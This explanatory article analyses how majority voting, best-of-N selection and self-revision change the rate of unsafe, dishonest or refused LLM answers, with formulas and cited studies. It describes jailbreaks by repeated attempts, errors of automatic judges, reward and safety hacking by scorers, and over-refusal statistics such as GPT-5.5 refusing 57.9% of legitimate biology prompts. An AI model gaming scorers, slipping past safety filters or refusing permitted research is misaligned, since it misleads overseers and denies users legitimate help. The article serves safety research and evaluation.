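# How majority voting, best-of-N selection and self-revision change the safety of language model answers

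## What happens between a model's samples and the answer a user sees?

Majority voting, best-of-N selection and self-revision are three ways of turning several outputs of a large language model into one answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies piece by piece. Each step involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies on different runs. Researchers developed the three methods to get better answers, such as more correct sums, better summaries and faster code. The methods also affect how often the system refuses dangerous requests, answers truthfully, or gives in to attempts to get around its safety training, and a method that helps with arithmetic could make any of these better or worse.

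### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until the response ends. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a sample is one complete response drawn from that distribution.

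The operator, meaning whoever runs the system, can widen or narrow the distribution with a setting called temperature, T. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens. One opens a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other opens a compliant answer and has a score of 0. At temperature T = 1, the refusal token has a probability of 0.88, which rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.73 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. An early token matters a good deal because every later token depends on it.

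One prompt can produce both refusals and compliant answers, and with small models it often does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of requests with mixed replies across five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which should give 0%; Larsen attributes the remainder to rounding differences on the graphics chips and noise in the labelling. Compliance was nevertheless lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because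 the replies were less coherent.

### Three aggregation methods

An aggregation method turns several samples or drafts into the one answer the system returns. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) separates parallel methods, which draw samples independently, from sequential ones, which show the model its earlier answers. Majority voting and best-of-N selection are parallel, and self-revision is sequential.

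Majority voting samples multiple responses to a question, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic and common-sense questions under the name self-consistency. The researchers sampled 40 responses per question, each with written reasoning, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 for most models. A small program then extracted the text after "The answer is" and ignored the reasoning. The method needs no training or second model, only a way to tell when two answers are equal.

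For a number that is easy. For free text it isn't, and Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, adding that open text would need some measure of whether two responses agree. Twenty refusals in twenty different wordings would otherwise be twenty candidates with one vote each. The way round this is to sort the responses into classes first, such as "refuses" and "complies", and to vote on the class. But then the choice of classes can decide the vote. Here are the 20 replies to that request for harmful instructions again, under three ways of sorting them:

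| Treatment of partial answers | Refuses | Partial | Complies | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class of their own | 3 | 9 | 8 | Partial answer |
| Counted as compliance | 3 | – | 17 | Compliance |
| Counted as refusal | 12 | – | 8 | Refusal |

Even after the vote, the winning class holds several different texts, and some further rule has to pick the one that the user gets.

Best-of-N selection avoids the sorting. It draws N samples, has a scoring model rate each one, and returns the sample with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, a model trained to score responses as a stand-in for human judgement. An early example comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, many thousands of times, and trained a model to output a single number *r* for each summary.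 Training minimises

−log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(other summary) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the model learns to score the preferred summary higher. Their main use for the score was to train a summarising model by reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection served as a simpler way of finding out how far one could push a score before quality suffered. Only differences between scores enter the formula, which has a consequence for safety: the method ranks the candidates it has, and if all N are bad it returns the best-scoring bad one, unless the operator adds a cut-off.

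In self-revision, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, so the method needs neither a vote count nor a scorer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, gives specific criticism of it in response to a second prompt, and rewrites it in response to a third, which includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop stops when the criticism contains a signal to stop or when it reaches a set limit, which was at most four rounds in the paper's experiments. The system then returns the last draft. Because no new information comes in from outside, a model that missed a problem while drafting may also miss it while criticising.

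Commercial products now do some of this out of the user's sight. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) credits the performance of that Google mode to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists results for a successor from February 2026. "Parallel reasoning" could mean a vote, a scoring model or something more elaborate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes in a long chain of thought before they reply. This resembles self-revision within a single sample, and an operator can still vote over such samples or select among them.

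### Two meanings of "best-of-N"

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also uses "best-of-N" for an attack. The attacker sends a harmful request N times and keeps the most harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, confuses the two uses by listing this attack as "Best-of-N" but citing a paper on selection by the operator.

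An operator's best-of-N selection and an attacker's repeated sampling both take a maximum over N draws, so the arithmetic looks alike. But the operator maximises a reward score and shows the user one response, while the attacker maximises harm and can read all N. Calling the attacker's practice "repeated attempts" is clearer and lets "best-of-N selection" keep its original meaning. The two can also happen together. If a system draws 8 samples for each query and an attacker queries it 100 times, the model produces 800 samples and the attacker sees 100, each chosen by the reward model from a set of 8. An attacker may also change the prompt between attempts, in which case the draws no longer come from a single distribution.

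### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Measuring refusal takes two sets of prompts: harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, where refusing is an error called over-refusal. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful set alone. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 biological research prompts. A model that rarely refuses these may have good judgement or may hardly refuse anything. To help tell which, *RefusalBench* adds 15 control prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and it ran each of these five times on 19 models. OpenAI scores "safe completion", meaning that the response does not break OpenAI's policies, and plots this against helpfulness on legitimate requests. On that measure, a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

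A statement is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reflects what the model believes and how sure it is. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's statements match its beliefs, but not whether they convey how sure it is. It first pressures the model to state something false, for instance in a press statement, then asks about the same fact three times without the pressure to establish what the model believes. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate accuracy score, so a model that gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure is honest but inaccurate. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model could get a perfect honesty score by never committing itself to anything. Any method that makes a model more evasive will therefore score well on this benchmark, and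 it's worth checking the evasion rate before calling the result honesty.

Reward hacking means that the proxy reward (the score the system optimises) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality the score is meant to measure) stalls or falls. Detecting it requires measuring both at several strengths of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers, each optimised harder for the score, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Past some point, people preferred the summarisers' output less often than the reward model predicted. The human comparisons are the expensive part of this test, but without them readers can't tell from a chart of proxy reward against N whether the answers are improving or the reward is being hacked.

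Jailbreak success depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The attack success rate at N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts yields a harmful response. OpenAI measures the defender's success instead, counting the model as successful at n attacks only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. OpenAI's attackers read each answer and adapt, so the n attacks are not independent samples of one prompt.

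### The errors of automatic judges

People rarely label these responses themselves. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can leave out the phrase and still contain nothing useful. Most studies now use a judge, a language model that reads the request and the response and returns a verdict.

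Mu compared six such tools with human labels. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, did best on a set of 400 responses. It matched the human label 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The tools were worse at identifying real successes in a second set of 330 responses, which contained no outright refusals. People confirmed only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge reported in that set, although its overall accuracy was 85.5%. The tools disagree partly because their definitions differ. StrongReject scores how specific and convincing a response is. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would never work.

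That study reports much lower accuracy. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests. Mu found the classifier of the same name 88.3% accurate. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because the human labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy on ordinary traffic, but it is more relevant after many attempts, when a single flagged response determines the result.

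A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 5.8% of replies, independently of one another, the judge would report a successful jailbreak on 45% of requests after 10 attempts and 95% after 50. Real errors cluster on particular requests, so the actual growth should be slower. Still, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed moved repeated attempts from the highest rate of any attack to the lowest. This correction is crude when a request has many flagged replies, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

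Adding judges helps less than one might hope because judges make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% on responses that every other judge got wrong. Judges can also err mostly in one direction. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. Changing the judge lowered Larsen's share of mixed requests for Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27.3% on the same responses. Labelling errors also affect honesty scores. The MASK benchmark's automatic labels agreed with manual ones on 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

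An operator may also use a judge within the aggregation method, to sort responses before a vote or to choose among N samples. Selection then favours responses that the judge wrongly passes. Safety hacking occurs when the selected response passes a learned safety filter but is unsafe. A researcher who grades the final answers with that same filter will record these unsafe responses as safe.

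## How does each method change the probability of an unsafe answer?

For a given request, model and temperature, let p be the probability that a single sample is unsafe. "Unsafe" can mean harmful, false or anything else the operator wants to avoid, as long as every sample is either safe or unsafe. Without aggregation, the user gets an unsafe answer with probability p. The running example uses p = 0.2 and five samples.

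### Majority voting

Suppose the operator sorts the samples into safe and unsafe and returns an answer from the larger class. An odd N rules out ties. The chance that exactly k of N independent samples are unsafe is C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The vote returns an unsafe answer when k is more than half of N, which happens with probability

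V = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k).

Statisticians call this sum a binomial tail. In the example, the chance of three unsafe samples is 0.0512, of four 0.0064 and of five 0.0003. Voting therefore cuts the risk from 0.2 to 0.058, or by about 70%. But on a request where p = 0.6, the same vote raises the risk to 0.68. With eleven samples, the two risks become 0.012 and 0.75. As N grows, the share of unsafe samples settles near p, so the risk tends to 0 if p is below one half and to 1 if p is above it.

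The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this result to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, about juries that choose between two verdicts by majority. The theorem assumes that jurors judge independently and that each is competent, meaning right more often than not. Samples are competent in this sense at p = 0.2 but not at p = 0.6, where adding more samples makes the majority more likely to be unsafe.

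### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the probability of an unsafe answer depends on the scoring model as well as on the number of samples, N, and the probability that each is unsafe, p. If the scorer always ranks safe samples above unsafe ones, the user gets an unsafe answer only when all N samples are unsafe, which has probability p^N. If it always ranks unsafe samples higher, the user gets an unsafe answer whenever at least one sample is unsafe, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 5, these probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.67. Every scorer falls within this range because it has to pick from the samples it gets. If the scores are unrelated to safety, selection is the same as choosing at random, and the risk stays at 0.2. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) makes the same point about correct and incorrect answers.

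Real scorers are somewhere in between, and their position can change with N. Suppose a scorer puts nine tenths of the unsafe samples below every safe one but puts the remaining tenth, 2% of all samples, above every safe one. The user then gets an unsafe answer if any sample belongs to that 2%, or if all N samples are low-scoring unsafe ones:

1 − 0.98^N + 0.18^N.

With best-of-N selection, the probability of an unsafe answer falls from 0.20 with one sample to 0.10 with five, then rises to 0.20 with eleven and 0.87 with 100. The scorer stays the same, but a larger N makes it more likely that the set includes the samples the scorer misjudges most. This is a safety version of reward overoptimization.

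Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a general form of this. In their setting a safety filter first removes some samples, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring one that remains. Choose any score t. Let A be the probability that a sample passes the filter, is safe and scores above t, and let B be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If no safe sample beats t and at least one unsafe sample does, the system returns an unsafe answer, so the risk is at least

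(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N.

If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe sample, then A = 0 and B = 0.01 for a suitable t, and the risk is at least 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The paper also constructs a case with only two possible outputs in which the upper limit holds exactly. The unsafe output has probability ε, so the risk is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. As ε approaches zero, so do the average errors of the filter and the reward model, but drawing a few times 1/ε samples still makes an unsafe answer almost certain. An operator who tests a scorer on typical responses could easily miss this risk, because it comes from the rare responses that get the highest scores.

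Picking at random among acceptable samples avoids the climb. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts or rejects each candidate, after which the system submits a random accepted one. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of safe samples and 10% of unsafe ones. With p = 0.2, an accepted sample is unsafe with probability

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.027,

whatever N is. Extra samples only make it less likely that the checker rejects everything, a chance that drops from 26% with one sample to 0.1% with five. The price is that the risk never falls below 0.027 once the system has something to return. Many systems, the paper notes, submit the candidate with the highest score instead, and for them the rare high scorers matter again.

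### Self-revision

Revision needs two numbers. Let a be the probability that one round turns a safe draft into an unsafe one, and b the probability that it turns an unsafe draft into a safe one. If u_i is the probability that the draft after i rounds is unsafe, then

u_{i+1} = (1 − b) u_i + a (1 − u_i), with u_0 = p.

The first term covers unsafe drafts that stay unsafe, and the second covers safe drafts that go bad. The probability stops changing when the two flows balance, at a/(a + b). Subtracting this value from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − a − b, so

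u_i = a/(a + b) + (1 − a − b)^i × (p − a/(a + b)).

Unless both rates are 0 or both are 1, the last term approaches zero with repeated revision, so the long-run risk does not depend on the first draft. This model is a two-state Markov chain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both derive it for correct and wrong answers. We can apply it to safety by relabelling the two states as safe and unsafe.

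With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, one round of revision lowers the example's probability of an unsafe answer from 0.20 to 0.14. Four rounds, which make five drafts in all, lower it to 0.095, close to the limit of 0.091. With a = b = 0.1, revision instead raises the probability to 0.26 after one round and 0.38 after four, with a limit of 0.5. In this case, a revision is as likely to fix an unsafe draft as to make a safe one unsafe, but the risk rises because safe drafts initially outnumber unsafe ones four to one.

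For the same reason, a revision prompt that helps a model that often gives unsafe answers can harm one that rarely does. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a model that starts at p = 0.02 rises to 0.059 after one round, nearly three times its initial risk. Revision lowers the risk only if p is above a/(a + b). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states this condition in terms of success rates. Revision leaves a 75% success rate unchanged if the model corrects failures at three times the rate at which it corrupts successes. For a 95% success rate, the correction rate has to be 19 times the corruption rate.

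### Revision changes answers in both directions

Measurements on questions with known answers show that a is above zero, so revision can do harm and more rounds do not always help. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new information and counted the changes in each direction. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 of 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 44 of 230 correct ones (19.1%). Accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, which hid the spoiled answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one point because it started at 89%, above the chain's limit of 87% for those two rates.

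Both rates can also be zero, in which case the risk stays at p no matter how many times the model revises its answer. OLMo-3-7B changed none of its GSM8K answers when it had to review them and reply KEEP or CHANGE. It wrote KEEP 869 times, and in another 432 cases the software treated an unclear reply as KEEP.

Safety also changes in both directions. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B revise its replies to harmful prompts without mentioning safety in the instructions. Replies changed from safe to unsafe almost twice as often as the reverse. This ratio compares counts, so it doesn't imply that a is larger than b. When most drafts are safe, even equal rates produce more changes for the worse. In the example with a = b = 0.1, the first round turns 8% of all drafts from safe to unsafe and 2% from unsafe to safe.

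Revision against explicit safety criteria can make many more answers safe than unsafe. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, that checks its draft against a written policy. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the share of safe answers rose from below 40% before reflection to over 90% after it. Even if no safe draft became unsafe, b, the share of unsafe drafts made safe, must have been at least five in six. The result is weak evidence about a, the share of safe drafts made unsafe, because few first drafts on this test were safe.

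The two safety results come from different models, prompts and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the critique. Zhang's BoolQ experiment comes closer, because it held the initial answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the instruction to reconsider. All five versions of the instruction lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change of answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. The rates a and b therefore depend on the model, the instruction and the questions, so an operator who rewrites the revision prompt has to measure them again.

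An operator can also combine revision with voting. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, revised each one separately and then took a majority vote. Individual revisions were noisy, but the vote removed many of the isolated mistakes they introduced. In the running example, one round of revision with a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, followed by a vote over five revised answers, gives a risk of 0.022, against 0.058 for the vote alone. With a = b = 0.1, the combination gives a risk of 0.11, which is lower than the 0.20 of a single unrevised sample but nearly twice the 0.058 from voting on the first drafts.

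### How well the assumptions hold

The voting and best-of-N formulas assume that samples are independent once the prompt is fixed. Ordinary sampling meets this assumption because the software draws each sample separately from the same distribution. Independent samples can still resemble each other if that distribution is narrow. When Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, by similarity of meaning, two samples fell into about 1.2 groups on average and 32 samples into only about 2.5. This repetition means that extra samples add little new, but the formulas still hold. Independence fails when candidates share text, as they do in methods that branch from a common beginning, and Wachi and colleagues exclude those methods from their theorems.

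Sorting every answer into two classes is a stronger assumption, because the choice of classes can change which answer wins a vote. The threshold of one half applies only when there are two classes. If the operator counts refusals and safe general advice as separate classes, each with 30% of samples, a harmful class with 40% wins. Yang, Yi and colleagues left voting out of their safety experiments because they considered it ill-defined in that setting. For best-of-N selection, two classes don't distinguish degrees of harm, so a scorer that rewards detail could pick the most harmful of several unsafe samples without changing the computed risk.

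Revision has the least secure assumption, which is that a and b stay the same from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that both rates should stay constant if the model sees only its latest answer. This argument doesn't cover Self-Refine, which also shows the model its older drafts and criticisms. In tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. They also set the accuracy of the initial answers to values from 0% to 100%, and the final accuracy converged to the same level each time, as the formula requires.

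The limits that *MarkovScale* predicts for another small model were off by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five sets of maths problems. Three of the errors were 0.1 points or less, so the other two averaged about 7 points. The predictions are accurate enough to tell us whether repeated revision will help on a given set of problems, but a 7-point error would matter a great deal for a system whose unsafe rate is supposed to be 1%.

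Reitich tested whether the outcome of a revision depends only on whether the current answer is right, or also on how that answer was produced. One model answered arithmetic problems after seeing another model's solution, and a third model then checked and fixed the result. Multiplying the rates of the two steps predicted the combined rates with average errors of 2 to 6 percentage points, though the largest error for any group of problems was 13 points. The test used a chain of different models rather than self-revision. Like the other tests, it measured correctness, so it is less clear whether the rates for refusals are equally steady.

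### Why averages over many requests mislead

All the formulas so far concern a single request. A benchmark usually reports the average of p over hundreds of them, and putting that average into the voting or best-of-N formula can give a badly wrong answer. Here are three sets of requests with the same average, 0.2:

| p across the requests | Majority vote of five | Best-of-5, scorer always favours safe | Best-of-5, scorer always favours unsafe |
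|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every request | 0.058 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 on a quarter, 0 on the rest | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1 on a fifth, 0 on the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the second set, voting makes the system less safe, even though the average p is far below one half. In the third, no selection rule makes a difference. Larsen's results suggest that real requests are often closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests drew only one kind of reply in 20 tries. How p varies across harmful requests also determines how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

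The average risk can change direction as N grows. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so accuracy on a mixed set can rise and then fall. Safety follows the same pattern if three quarters of requests have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.6. The average risk is 0.30 with one sample, 0.21 with five and 0.20 with eleven. It then rises towards 0.25, so an experiment that stopped at eleven samples would show only the improvement.

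Variation between requests affects revision less at first. The one-round formula is linear in p, so if a and b are the same for every request, the average p gives the average result exactly. Over more rounds, differences in a and b start to matter. Suppose every request has p = 0.2, half have a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, and the other half have a = b = 0.1. The pooled rates are a = 0.075 and b = 0.3, which give a limit of 0.2, so the pooled formula predicts no change. This is correct after one round, when the two halves are at 0.14 and 0.26 and average 0.20. In the long run the halves approach 0.09 and 0.5, and the average rises to 0.30.

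Pooled rates also transfer poorly to a different mix of requests. In one of Reitich's arithmetic experiments, they predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. When the test problems came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and estimating the rates separately for each level reduced it to 3.8. Estimating rates for each question would in principle be better still, but *MarkovScale* tried this, found the estimates unstable and went back to averages for each set of problems.

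### Three predictions

Majority voting should make the kind of answer a model usually gives to a request, safe or unsafe, even more likely. To test this, a researcher can use one batch of samples to estimate p, the probability that a single answer is unsafe, for each request, then take a majority vote over a separate batch. Voting should lower the risk of an unsafe answer where p is below one half and raise it where p is above. If voting reliably made answers safer on requests with p = 0.8, that would count against the prediction.

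The safety of best-of-N answers should depend on how the scorer ranks responses, especially the highest-scoring ones. The cleanest test is to keep the samples fixed and change the scorer. If the unsafe rate is nearly the same with a scorer trained for helpfulness as with one trained for safety, then either the prediction is wrong or p is so close to 0 or 1 that the samples for each request were nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe.

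The effect of self-revision on safety should depend on the criteria used in the critique. Revising the same drafts should make them safer if the critique checks for harm, and less safe if it checks only for unhelpfulness and counts refusals as faults. A test of this needs to report both how many unsafe drafts became safe and how many safe drafts became unsafe, because a net change of zero could mean that revision left every draft unchanged or that the two numbers were equal.

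## Does majority voting make refusals more reliable?

Majority voting can change a refusal only if the sampled replies disagree, so its value depends on how often they do. Larsen made the most detailed count, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful requests without adding any jailbreak text. The requests came from two standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. A judge model labelled the 20 replies to each request, five at each of four temperatures, as refusals, partial answers or compliance.

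### How often samples disagree

At temperature 0, the label changed between seeds on 7.8% of requests, averaged over the four models. At temperature 1 it changed on 19.4%.

Some of the disagreement at temperature 0 comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. If the judge were equally erratic on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81 requests on which this model's label changed. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B found only 1 inconsistent set in 643. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, also found that refusal verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases between repeated greedy runs, which involve no deliberate randomness.

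Newer models show the same pattern at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten replies at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of these replies were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was coherent and didn't refuse.

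Larsen also measured how often the label of a single reply matches the majority label of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, a single reply matched 92.5% of the time, the majority of three replies 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. Larsen calls the 20-reply majority the ground truth, but it only records what the model usually does. If a model complies with a harmful request in 15 of 20 replies, the "true" label is compliance. The 92.5% figure therefore means that a 20-reply vote would change about one single-reply label in 13, towards safety or away from it.

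The effect of voting depends a good deal on temperature. At temperature 0, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, so voting rarely changed the result. At temperature 1, the figure was 90.3%. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single reply is one of the five.

Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, but the experiment measures only how consistent the labels become, not whether the voted answers are less harmful.

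### Borderline requests

Majority voting has the largest effect when no label clearly dominates the replies. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. The copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. A likely reason is that safety training gives clear guidance about self-harm but much less about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

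Two of these copyright requests show what a vote would do. The table gives the chance that the system refuses, first with one reply and then with a majority vote of five, if the 20 replies reflect the model's true shares:

| Replies (refuse / partial / comply) | Partial answers count as refusals | Partial answers count as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 7 / 3 | 85% → 97% | 50% → 50% |
| 2 / 11 / 7 | 65% → 76% | 10% → 1% |

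Voting makes the second request's outcome more predictable under either rule for partial answers. It makes compliance more likely if partial answers count as compliance, and refusal more likely if they count as refusals. The choice of rule affects many requests. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests drew more than one label across the 20 replies. That share falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

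The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests, where refusing is the error. If a model answers a harmless question 30% of the time, a majority vote over five samples lowers that to 16%. If the model answers 60% of the time, the vote raises that to 68%.

Current commercial models do give mixed replies of this kind. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 60 questions, ten times each in fresh conversations. Each question asked for a critical opinion about a class of institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about known problems. Whether a model should answer is debatable, but the questions aren't dangerous. Asked directly, Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 3.7%. These rates aren't typical of ordinary questions, because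 Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries.

A broader sample suggests that many false refusals are too stable for a vote to change. Jordan also ran 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets once on each of six models, then repeated every refused prompt four times, except the openly harmful ones. Of the resulting 4,518 pairs of a model and a refused prompt, only 399 (about 9%) then produced a clear mix of refusals and other replies. The rest include prompts that the model refused every time, prompts it never refused again, and prompts on which the two judges disagreed too often to tell.

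Voting could also worsen over-refusal. In *RefusalBench*, three models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them. If it had a 57.9% chance of refusing each prompt, a majority vote over five answers would raise its refusal rate to 65%. If it instead always refused the same prompts and always answered the others, voting would change nothing.

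Howard and colleagues stabilise refusals with less computation than voting, which has to generate five replies for a vote of five. Their system begins a greedy reply, returns it if it turns out to be a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples normally. In their tests at temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that were preserved from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical waiting time for other replies. Neither method corrects a model that refuses the wrong things, since false refusals under greedy decoding are preserved too.

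### Voting on multiple-choice safety questions

The largest published test of voting that is labelled a safety test measures knowledge of law and safety rather than refusals. For *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote 24,860 multiple-choice questions, based mainly on legal material from mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects ranging from national security to housing, consumer rights and animal welfare. They drew five answers per question from each of 20 models, at a temperature 0.1 above each model's default, and took the most common choice.

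Majority voting raised the average accuracy of 18 models. GPT-4o gained 0.8 percentage points, to 81.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4, to 76.6%. Vicuna-7B, an older open model whose answers varied the most, gained the most. Models that gave the same answer nearly every time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed. Only Vicuna-13B clearly got worse, losing 0.6 points from a starting accuracy of about 30%.

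This is roughly what one would expect from a vote. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, so Vicuna-7B could gain even though it was right less than half the time. For a model as weak as Vicuna-13B, the most common answer is often wrong, and voting then selects it more reliably.

But knowing which choice is lawful is different from declining to help with an unlawful one. Refusing can even lower the score on this benchmark. Cao and colleagues found many refusals in the weaker models' replies, with Vicuna-7B refusing the most questions, 721. Some of the benefit of voting may therefore have come from outvoting occasional refusals, though the published results don't separate this from better legal knowledge.

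Multiple-choice questions also suppress refusals directly. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. Without options, Llama refused some questions in six or more of ten samples. With options, both models almost always picked a letter, even on the questions they otherwise refused most. Choosing the correct option also did not predict whether a model would refuse the same question without options. So a gain from voting in one format is very weak evidence about refusals in the other.

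### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

One family of jailbreak defences does put refusals to a vote, but it changes the prompt between samples. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes N copies of the user's prompt, alters each one at random, for instance by swapping some characters, and sends them all to the model. A judge J gives each reply a 1 if the jailbreak worked and a 0 if it didn't. The verdict is

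V = 1 if (1/N) Σ_j J(reply_j) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise,

where γ is a threshold. With γ = 1/2, this is an ordinary majority vote. The system then returns one of the replies that agree with the verdict, so if most copies produce harmful replies, the user gets a harmful reply.

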